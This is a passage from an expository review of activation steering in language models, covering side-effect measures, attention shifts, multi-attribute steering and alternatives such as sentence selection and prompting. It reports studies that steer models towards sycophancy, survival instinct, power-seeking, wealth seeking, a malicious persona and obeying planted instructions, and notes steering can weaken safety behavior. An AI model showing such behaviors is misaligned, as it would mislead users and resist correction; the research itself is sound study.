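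However, good separation may be a less reliable guide for planned attributes, because a model can encode information about its response without using it. Cox and colleagues could predict GPT-OSS 20B's answers to the Anachronisms questions well but could hardly steer them.

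## What else changes when a model is steered?

A steered response can show the intended attribute and still be worse than the unsteered one. Shortening a model's reasoning often reduced its accuracy, and models steered towards a wrong answer invented facts to support it. These problems are easy to detect on questions with known answers. For other text, researchers use several indirect measures, and each misses some kinds of damage.

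### How researchers measure side effects

*Perplexity* measures how improbable a second language model finds a text. If that model gives the n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

A text whose tokens each have a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Garbled text has a high perplexity, while text that repeats itself has a low one, because after a few repetitions the next is easy to predict.

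In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found that perplexity and fluency ratings disagreed for LLaDA, a *diffusion language model*. Such a model starts from masked text and refines all positions in parallel over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. When they steered two or three attributes during part of this process, LLaDA's average perplexity fell from 7.1 to 4.3, which looks like an improvement, but a judge model's fluency rating also fell, from 3.56 to 2.30 on a scale of 1 to 5. The two measures mostly agreed for the three other diffusion models they tested.

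Counting repeated phrases catches this kind of failure but misses nonsense without repetition. A judge model can catch both. The judge that Kang and colleagues used gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for relevance and coherence, but it isn't instructed to check whether the response is true. Judge models' ratings also differ from people's. Zhou and colleagues' judge matched the human consensus on fluency in 73% of cases, with most disagreements in the middle of the scale.

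Kang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards German and brevity and asked it how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is. In translation, it replied, "Vaccines protect against infections: No infection: No illness, no pain." They list this reply as a success, although the German contains grammatical errors and the reply doesn't address herd immunity.

Failures to follow a required format are easy to count, but a response in the right format can still be wrong. Scores on unrelated tasks show lost abilities more directly. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) gave school mathematics problems to a model steered towards power-seeking. In one response, the model wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although the problem included it. Perplexity and a coherence judge could both miss such an error, because the sentence is fluent and relevant. Benchmark scores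 reveal little about the quality of longer text. None of these measures covers safety behavior, which steering can also weaken.

### Activations that no prompt produces

The number of possible prompts up to a given length is finite, so the activations they produce at one layer are isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding a steering vector to one of these activations would give an activation that another such prompt produces only by coincidence.

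Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that this coincidence has probability zero. They take the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt, as a function of the model's weights θ:

g(θ) = ‖h(other prompt) − (h(prompt) + v)‖²

The function g is *real-analytic*, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g is not zero, so the second case holds. A model that starts from random weights therefore has no chance of an exact match, even after a finite amount of training. The proof also covers difference-in-means vectors, even though these depend on the weights too. If someone chooses the steering vector v to match another prompt's activation exactly, the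 two runs still differ at the next token.

The theorem covers only exact matches. Even an edit a billion times smaller than the activation would leave an activation that matches no prompt, but it would do no harm, so the theorem can't explain why strong steering damages text. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers.

Mishra and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how far steered activations are from ordinary ones. They tested three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. The algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary in the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered every prompt from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token.

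They then took the nearest token at each position, which usually reproduced the original prompt. For example, a vector for a malicious persona made Llama-3.2-1B advise an ambitious employee not to waste time on mediocre people. The nearest prompt was the user's original question, and without steering the model answered it with ordinary advice about setting clear goals. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of another prompt. The algorithm considers only prompts of the same length, but searches for longer prompts also failed.

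It is harder to establish whether this distance causes damage. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's activations were from those it produces when the prompt asks for the attributes. Without steering, the average distance was 24.9 on one of their measures. Adding several vectors at constant strength increased it to 28.5, while adjusting the strength to the context reduced it to 18.1 and preserved more of the model's knowledge. This fits the idea that unnatural activations cause damage, but the adjustment also changes when and how strongly the vectors act, so the smaller distance may not be what preserved the knowledge.

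Activation patching avoids the problem at the patched position because the new activation comes from a real prompt, but combining that activation with the rest of the text is still artificial.

### Directions that carry other attributes

Suppose the positive reviews used to build a sentiment vector are also more formal than the negative ones. If the averages for sentiment and formality are (3, 2) in the positive group and (−1, 0) in the negative group, the vector is their difference, (4, 2). Adding half of it raises sentiment by 2 and formality by 1.

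Zhou and colleagues found such overlap in the features of diffusion models. They ranked features by how strongly each distinguishes positive from negative reviews. Features further down the list increasingly affected formality too, so they steered with only the top 20. Even so, attributes they were not steering shifted by as much as 57 percentage points in MDLM, a model with 124 million parameters. Part of this interference is unavoidable because positive texts tend to be more formal.

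Vectors for planned attributes can also capture other attributes. Sheng and colleagues derived their vector for reasoning length from differences in problem difficulty, and Miao and Ungar's confidence vectors also lowered accuracy. Kumaran removed the overlap between stated confidence and answer probability by subtracting one vector's projection onto the other, but this method works only if the researcher already knows which other attribute to look for.

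### Attention that moves to the wrong tokens

Steering can also change which earlier tokens a model attends to. Each attention head computes a list of numbers called a *query* for the current token and a list called a *key* for every token it can attend to. The dot product of the query with a token's key gives that token a score, and the head converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Luo and colleagues studied steering that adds a vector r to the query. At strength λ, the score of token j changes by

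δⱼ = λ(r·kⱼ)/√d

where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the number of entries in it. If all scores changed by the same amount, the weights would stay the same. Attention therefore moves from one token to another only if r has a different dot product with their keys.

In ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these *focus tokens* and the others *tail tokens*. Steering often moved attention from focus to tail tokens, more so at higher strengths. Removing every direction in r that affects attention would prevent this shift, but it would also remove the steering, because a query acts only through attention. When Luo and colleagues removed even a modest share of these directions, most of the steering effect disappeared.

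Their method, SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), removes only the part of r that moves attention between the two groups:

1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and find, for each head, the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the attention.
2. Subtract the keys of tail tokens from the keys of focus tokens, and find the few directions that account for 90% of the total squared length of these differences.
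3. Subtract from r its projection onto each of these directions.
4. Use the result in the 20% of heads where r, relative to its length, most disturbs the balance between focus and tail tokens. Keep the original r in all other heads.

In a toy head, the two focus tokens have the keys (5, 1) and (5, −1), and the two tail tokens have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The differences between focus and tail keys are (5, 0), (5, 2), (5, −2) and (5, 0). The first entry accounts for 93% of their squared length, so step 3 removes the first entry of r. If r is (−1, 2), the new vector is (0, 2). With λ = 1 and ignoring √d, the scores change as follows:

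| Token | Key | Change from (−1, 2) | Change from (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | (5, 1) | −3 | +2 |
| Focus | (5, −1) | −7 | −2 |
| Tail | (0, 1) | +2 | +2 |
| Tail | (0, −1) | −2 | −2 |

The original vector lowers the focus tokens' scores by 5 on average and leaves the tail average unchanged. The new vector changes neither average but still moves attention from one focus token to the other. Luo and colleagues suspect that this kind of shift keeps SKOP effective, though they haven't tested it directly.

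The next table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, is scored from 1 to 4. TruthfulQA is another steering target here, while IFBench (following instructions) and GSM8K (school mathematics) measure side effects.

| Method | Corrigibility | TruthfulQA | IFBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 46.1 | 26.2% | 75.2% |
| Query steering | 3.22 | 66.1 | 11.5% | 22.5% |
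| Query steering with SKOP | 3.19 | 65.9 | 25.0% | 66.6% |
| Panickssery and colleagues' method | 2.79 | 76.8 | 14.5% | 14.0% |

SKOP keeps nearly all of query steering's effect and restores most of the lost performance. The losses without SKOP are unusually large, partly because Luo and colleagues chose each steering strength only for its effect on the steered behavior. Splitting the vectors in the riskiest heads gives more direct evidence about the cause. The part that SKOP removes caused most of the damage, and the part it keeps produced most of the steering effect.

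Steering did more damage in long texts. Luo and colleagues hid a piece of information in a 16,000-token text and steered the model to put its response in quotation marks. The model retrieved the information in 98% of cases without steering, 73% with query steering and 88% with SKOP.

Most experiments on planned attributes add a vector to the residual stream, which changes queries, keys and MLP outputs at once, so it is unknown how much of the damage comes from attention. Damage to attention could matter a great deal for a plan that the model retrieves through attention, such as a rhyme stored at the end of the previous line.

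### Several attributes at once

A user may want an answer that is both short and in German. Kang and colleagues added a language vector and a brevity vector in the same run, each at the layer where it had worked best alone (layers 6 and 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). They combined the scores for language, length reduction and relevance using a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

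Steering generally scored below prompting for both attributes, and the results varied widely between languages. Qwen2.5-14B did best of the four models and Llama-3.1-8B worst. Kang and colleagues suggest that the language and brevity vectors interfere because they overlap slightly, especially for languages that need many tokens. But this overlap appears in late layers, and they added both vectors in the first half of each model, where the two are close to orthogonal. The length score may also contribute to the differences between languages, since it counts tokens and so penalizes languages that need more of them to express the same content.

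Even orthogonal vectors can interfere with each other through later layers. The language vector changes the activation to which the model later adds the brevity vector, so a strength that worked for brevity alone may now be too high or too low. Results from Gurgurov and colleagues support this explanation, although the researchers did not test brevity. They combined nine languages with 14 behavioral directions, such as formal or humorous writing. At constant strength, pairs of vectors scored an average of 49.6 out of 100 across nine models, compared with 72.4 for prompting.

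The steering vectors hardly canceled each other out. In Llama-3.1-8B, the length of the combined edit was on average 0.74 times the sum of its parts' lengths. Two orthogonal vectors of equal length would give 0.71.

Combining vectors also greatly reduced the models' general knowledge. On four benchmarks, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one vector at constant strength, 41.6% with two and 39.2% with three. Guessing would score about 31%.

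### Changing when and how strongly a vector acts

Three remedies still add a vector but apply it more selectively. Gurgurov and colleagues adjust the vector's strength to the context. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents MAT-STEER, which concentrates the edit on selected tokens. Zhou and colleagues apply the edit when an attribute is forming. The table compares each remedy with a less selective method.

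| Remedy | Compared with | Steering effect | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gates, several vectors | Constant strength | Combined score for pairs rises from 49.6 to 82.5 | Knowledge benchmarks rise from 41.6% to 63.9% (70.7% without steering) |
| Selected tokens (MAT-STEER) | LITO, the best earlier steering method tested | TruthfulQA accuracy rises from 58.6% to 61.9% | GPT-4 rates its responses higher in 56% of comparisons |
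| Timed edits, one attribute, MDLM | Same strength at every step | Classifier confidence stays near 89% | Perplexity falls from 86.3 to 59.7 (46.0 without steering) |

**Gates.** Like Heyman and Vandeputte, Gurgurov and colleagues compute each vector's strength from the current activation. They do this at every layer, using functions called gates. The vectors stay fixed, and training adjusts only the gates so that the model assigns a higher probability to texts with the desired attributes. Gates that were trained separately and then combined scored only 64.8. Training them together raised the score to 82.5, presumably because each gate could then adapt to the changes made by the other vector. However, joint training must be repeated for each combination of attributes, and the model still loses almost 7 points on the knowledge benchmarks.

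**Selected tokens.** MAT-STEER gives each attribute a gate between 0 and 1 at every token. Training moves the activations of undesirable responses towards those of desirable ones. It penalizes opening gates where the activation is already desirable and opening many gates elsewhere. Another penalty keeps the attributes' steering vectors close to orthogonal. The method then rescales each edited activation to its original length. Without rescaling, TruthfulQA accuracy falls from 61.9% to 59.9%.

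Some evidence suggests that steering selectively helps. In a simplified version of the method, adding a penalty for opening many gates raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 53.8% to 56.7%. The experiment meant to isolate the choice of tokens is less useful because it seems to mix results from two models. Its unsteered scores match those of Qwen2.5-7B, while its MAT-STEER scores match those of Llama-3.1-8B.

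It is also unclear how well MAT-STEER preserves response quality. The paper's fluency test checks whether a response is closer to correct or incorrect reference answers, which measures content rather than fluency. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to reproduce the method and found it difficult to tune. The second attribute often had little visible effect, though they note that this doesn't show the method fails in general.

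**Timing.** In MDLM, half of the topic signal appears within the first 2% of the refinement steps, while half of the sentiment signal takes 23% of the steps to appear. Zhou and colleagues divide the process into blocks and steer each block in proportion to how much the attribute's features grow in it. If the block with the most growth accounts for 40% of the total and another accounts for 10%, their weights are 1 and 0.25.

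An idealized calculation shows why varying the steering strength across steps can help. Suppose that steering at step t with strength αₜ shifts the attribute by sₜαₜ and lowers quality by ½cₜαₜ². For a given total quality loss, the total shift is largest when αₜ is proportional to sₜ/cₜ. Take two steps with c = 1, s₁ + s₂ = 4 and a total quality loss of 1. Steering with strength 1 at both steps shifts the attribute by 4. If the attribute responds only at the first step (s₁ = 4, s₂ = 0), steering only there shifts it by 5.7 for the same quality loss. If it responds equally at both steps, varying the strength does no better than keeping it equal.

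The evidence for timed steering is mixed. At equal classifier confidence, it gave better quality than constant steering in 82% of comparisons. But at equal quality, it gave higher confidence in only 47%, although a method that loses less quality at the same confidence should also reach higher confidence at the same quality. In SEDD, another small diffusion model, timing returned perplexity almost to its unsteered level but reduced confidence from 97.7% to 89.1%. In DREAM, where all the attributes form in the last quarter of the process, timing made the text from combined steering less fluent.

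Zhou and colleagues did not test models that write from left to right. In such models, the equivalent would be to edit only the tokens and layers where an attribute is settled. This suits rhymes in Gemma3 27B, which a single edit at the newline can change, but it would probably not suit summary length in Llama-2, which required an edit at every output token.

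## Is there a better way to control the output than adding a vector?

All of these remedies edit the activations. A researcher can instead use the activations only to predict how a response will continue, and choose among sentences that the unedited model has written. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues developed such a method for reasoning models in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026).

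They object that the usual steering vector, a difference in means, typically compares finished responses that show a behavior with finished responses that don't. It therefore captures *detection features*, which respond to behavior already in the text. They argue that changing what a model is going to do requires *prediction features*, which indicate behavior still to come.

### Forecasting a behavior from each sentence

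Kortukov and colleagues studied six behaviors in four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: wealth seeking, survival instinct, refusing harmful requests, obeying instructions planted in a text, *myopic reward* and *sycophancy*. Myopic reward is a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. To measure sycophancy, they had the models judge Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong according to most readers. A model counted as sycophantic if it sided with the writer.

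Under sampling, the same prompt often leads to different outcomes. Depending on the model and behavior, 23% to 88% of prompts produced both outcomes within ten attempts. For these prompts there is no single outcome to predict, so the researchers gave every sentence a probability as its label:

1. Generate a response and cut it off after a given sentence.
2. Have the model finish the shortened response at least ten times.
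3. Record the share of these continuations that show the behavior.

Trivial differences in wording can change the labels a lot. In one example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with a request 70% of the time after opening with "Okay, so I need to", but 40% of the time after "Alright, so I need to".

A linear probe then predicted these probabilities from the activation at the end of each sentence. Its average error was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice behaviors (myopic reward, wealth seeking and survival instinct) and mostly 0.1 to 0.2 for the others. It put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and behavior.

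These accuracies are hard to interpret when a behavior is rare. GPT-OSS 20B made the wealth-seeking choice in only 7.7% of its responses, so a probe that always answered "unlikely" would be right for most sentences. The probe's average error is better evidence, because it was always well below the error from predicting the dataset's mean.

To test detection features, Kortukov and colleagues trained the same kind of probe only on activations from final answers. Its forecasts during the reasoning were much worse, especially early on, and it caught up only at the final answer. They conclude that models represent past and future behavior differently. But this probe's training data contained no reasoning, which also differs from a final answer in style and position. Those differences could explain the poor forecasts even if the model represented past and future behavior along the same direction.

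### Choosing among sampled sentences

The steering method, *Future Probe Controlled Generation*, builds a response one sentence at a time:

1. Sample ten candidates for the next sentence from the unedited model.
2. Run the model on each candidate and record the activation at its end.
3. Use the probe to estimate how likely the behavior is after each candidate.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest estimate, or the lowest to suppress the behavior.
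5. Repeat until the response is complete.

To rank sentences, they used a probe with a hidden layer, which was slightly more accurate than the linear one. They could do this because ranking, unlike adding a steering vector, doesn't require a single direction.

Each table cell gives three percentages, for steering against the behavior, no steering, and steering towards it. Format failures are responses without a recognizable answer. The researchers excluded them when computing how often the behavior occurred.

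| Model | Myopic reward | Format failures | Sycophancy | Format failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5, 46, 89 | 0, 0, 0 | 14, 70, 94 | 8, 0, 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4, 26, 77 | 0, 0, 0 | 33, 70, 88 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10, 24, 60 | 0, 0, 2 | 43, 59, 87 | 0, 0, 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 3, 18, 69 | 0, 0, 0 | 40, 66, 88 | 1, 0, 1 |

Both behaviors moved in the intended direction in every model, usually with few format failures. The main exception in the table is R1-Distill-Llama-8B on sycophancy, where only 85% of responses gave a verdict. Of those, 94% were sycophantic. If all the failures counted as not sycophantic, the rate would be 80%, still above the unsteered 70%.

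The method does little damage because the model writes every sentence without interference. Choosing the best of ten candidates can make any particular sentence at most ten times as likely as it would normally be at that point. However, the method can't select a sentence that the model never generates. Steering towards wealth seeking raised its frequency only from 8% to 25% in GPT-OSS 20B and from 13% to 32% in QwQ-32B. But QwQ-32B went from 18% to 69% on myopic reward despite its low starting rate, presumably because small advantages accumulate over many sentences.

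### Selection compared with activation steering

To compare sentence selection with adding a vector, Kortukov and colleagues built difference-in-means vectors from final answers and added them at every generated token. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they used the strongest setting that kept format failures below 10%. Average perplexity rose in 9 of 12 combinations of behavior and direction with these vectors, but in only 1 of 12 with sentence selection. The two methods were about equally strong. In the main text, they report that selection had more effect on three behaviors and slightly less on refusal and sycophancy, but in the appendix they report that it had more effect on all six.

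The comparison somewhat disadvantages activation steering. The researchers scaled each vector to the length of an average activation and tried strengths only in steps of 0.5, so even the weakest edit was half as long as the activation. In the abstention experiment on Gemma 3 27B, edits of at most 6% had large effects, so weaker edits might have done less damage here too. Perplexity also favors a method that only picks from the model's own samples.

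On the other models, which method steers better depends on the behavior. Qwen3-14B showed much the same pattern as R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In GPT-OSS 20B, activation steering was stronger for three behaviors but broke almost every response for the other three, while selection could still steer those. The paper reports no loss of quality from selection in those three cases, yet 18% of the responses that selection steered towards wealth seeking had no valid answer. In QwQ-32B, activation steering was usually stronger but failed on survival instinct, where selection worked.

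Selecting among candidate sentences takes much more computation than adding an existing vector, which takes almost none. With ten candidates per sentence, the model generates roughly ten times as much text, although even two candidates made a noticeable difference. Labeling the training data takes even more computation. A response of 40 sentences needs at least 400 continuations, so ten responses of that length to each of 100 prompts would need at least 400,000.

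The method also provides little evidence about whether the model uses the information in its activations, because any good forecast could rank the candidates, even one from outside the model. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* describes an earlier method by Yang and Klein in which a separate model predicts whether an unfinished text will end up with the desired attribute. Kortukov and colleagues never add the prediction direction to the activations, so they don't test whether it would steer better than a detection direction.

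### Vectors from just before the behavior

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the missing one, though on ordinary chat models. They steered towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, using many emojis or refusing to answer, and varied only which activations the vector came from. They counted a response as a success if it showed the target and was still readable.

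| Text behind the vector | Activation used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last token | 34% | 51% | 59% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Average of all tokens | 23% | 53% | 52% |
| Answer only | Average of all tokens | 12% | 19% | 28% |

Vectors from the point just before the answer did far better than vectors from the answer alone, even though only the answer contains the behavior. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends on what the model is about to do. But the first two rows also involve an explicit instruction to show the behavior, which the third lacks. Vectors from texts with both an instruction and an answer did nearly as well in two of the three models, so part of the advantage may come from the instruction.

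The same problem affects their test on word relations, such as giving the opposite of "big". Vectors from the token just before the answer steered much better than vectors from a text that contained the answer, "small". But the prompts for the first kind of vector included an instruction, worked examples or both, while the text for the second contained only the word pair.

In their other experiment, they kept the source text fixed. They took vectors from texts with an instruction, a question and an answer, then removed from them the direction they had found just before the behavior. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, so these vectors evidently work partly because they contain some of that direction.

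Ye and colleagues got the best vectors by subtracting the activation for a matched prompt. For example, if a prompt contained an instruction to write about dogs, some examples, and a question with an unfinished answer ending in "my", they subtracted the activation for the question and unfinished answer alone. Compared with subtracting ordinary negative examples, this raised average success from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 58% to 73% in Qwen and from 35% to 55% in Llama.

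Ye and colleagues report these rates for the best layers and strengths they found, so the rates overstate what a user should expect. The source token also comes immediately before the behavior or its next appearance, not hundreds of tokens earlier. The results are good evidence about where to get a steering vector, but they do not show that the model had stored a plan.

### Asking the model

Most users would ask the model for what they want. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with a range of steering methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. A judge scored each response 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the user's request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

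Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.239 for difference-in-means vectors and 0.165 for features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into learned directions. Prompting scored higher even though the strength of the steering methods was tuned separately for each concept.

The benchmark also tests how well each method recognizes a concept in a text. Linear probes had an average AUC of 0.940 on this task, better than asking a language model. But their weights scored only 0.098 when used as steering vectors, so a direction that detects a concept very well can still be nearly useless for making a model produce it.

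In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the steering scores by using labeled data to choose better features and tuning the strength for each one. The new scores were close to those of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but still below those of prompting. They note that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because the model was trained to follow instructions. That is a reasonable defense of the features as a research tool, but it doesn't matter to someone choosing a method of control.

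In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of responses to the same request, one with a given concept and one without it. They trained each vector so that adding it would make the response with the concept more likely, and removing its direction would make the other response more likely. The table compares these vectors with prompting and with Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating edits, on one set of 500 AxBench concepts per model.

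| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained on pairs of responses | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Edits at all layers, trained to imitate prompting | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Training to imitate a prompt can therefore produce better results than the prompt itself. The results improved because the responses included the concept more reliably, but the smaller model's responses also became noticeably less relevant to the user's request. Training also required 72 examples per concept, whereas an instruction requires none.

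Heyman and Vandeputte also tested three personality traits: sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. At the same coherence as prompting, their edits produced slightly stronger traits in two Llama models and clearly stronger ones in Qwen2.5-7B, where the edits averaged 84 out of 100 and prompting averaged 72. Difference-in-means vectors scored 35 or less in all three models.

Prompting did better on formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 86% of them with a prompt and 72% with the best imitation method, though the gap was small or absent in the other three models. Some of these instructions include a number, as in "Include two sections", which the edits, like the brevity vectors, can't convey. On instructions without such details, edits at all layers did better than prompting in three of the four models.

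Prompting alone reached 62% to 86% accuracy, depending on the model. Adding a single-layer version of the edits raised this to 83% to 93%, but coherence fell by up to 6 points out of 100.

### Changing the scores of tokens

A third kind of control adjusts the scores from which the software picks the next token, after the model's last layer. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* presents SWAI, a method that needs neither activations nor training. It first counts how often each token occurs in texts with the desired attribute and in texts without it. It then takes the logarithm of the ratio between the token's odds in the two sets of texts and divides it by its standard error. The result measures how typical the token is of the attribute.

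At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the scores of the 50 most typical of the attribute. This multiplies their odds against the other 50 by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Restricting the change to likely tokens keeps out words that suit the attribute but not the sentence.

The tests covered reading level, politeness and toxicity. With Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model identified the intended reading level, out of three, in 85% of texts produced with SWAI, compared with 37% for prompting and 33% for guessing. For politeness, the figures were 77% with SWAI and 57% with prompting. Shuffling the table of token scores lowered accuracy by 25 to 46 points across these two tasks, so the results depend on the choice of tokens and not just on disturbing the output.

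The advantage over prompting is less impressive than it looks, because the experiments used base models that were not trained to follow instructions. The experiments also did not compare the method with activation steering.

SWAI suits attributes that result from many small word choices. It is less suited to controlling a planned answer, because the entry for "yes" in its table stays the same throughout the reasoning, and raising the word's score doesn't make the reasoning support it. Length depends mostly on when the model stops, which ordinary word counts don't capture. DyCon addresses this by combining changes to token scores with an estimate from the activations.

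### When access to activations helps

The methods in this section have mostly faced different tests, and none of them has faced the rhyme or answer experiments.

| Method | Main attributes tested | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence selection | Six behavioral choices in reasoning models | Reading activations |
| Prompting and steering that imitates it | Concepts, personality traits, formatting | The prompt; editing activations |
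| Changes to token scores (SWAI) | Reading level, politeness, toxicity | Token scores |

A prompt is the obvious starting point for an attribute that a user can name and a chat model already understands, such as brevity or a cautious tone. Kang and colleagues' vectors for brevity and language generally did worse than prompts.

An edit has an advantage over prompting when someone else can write part of the prompt. Later text can override an instruction to avoid a topic, but the software applies an edit at every token regardless of what the user writes. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that their trained edits kept suppressing a concept under attacks that overrode prompt instructions.

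Activations can also reveal information that prompting the model does not, such as how long its response will be. A developer can use this kind of prediction to stop a response early, choose another sentence, or adjust the steering strength, as Miao and Ungar did for stated confidence.

Experiments on planning also need this access because an instruction to end a line with "light" stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it at any later token. Editing the model's activations at the newline leaves the text unchanged.
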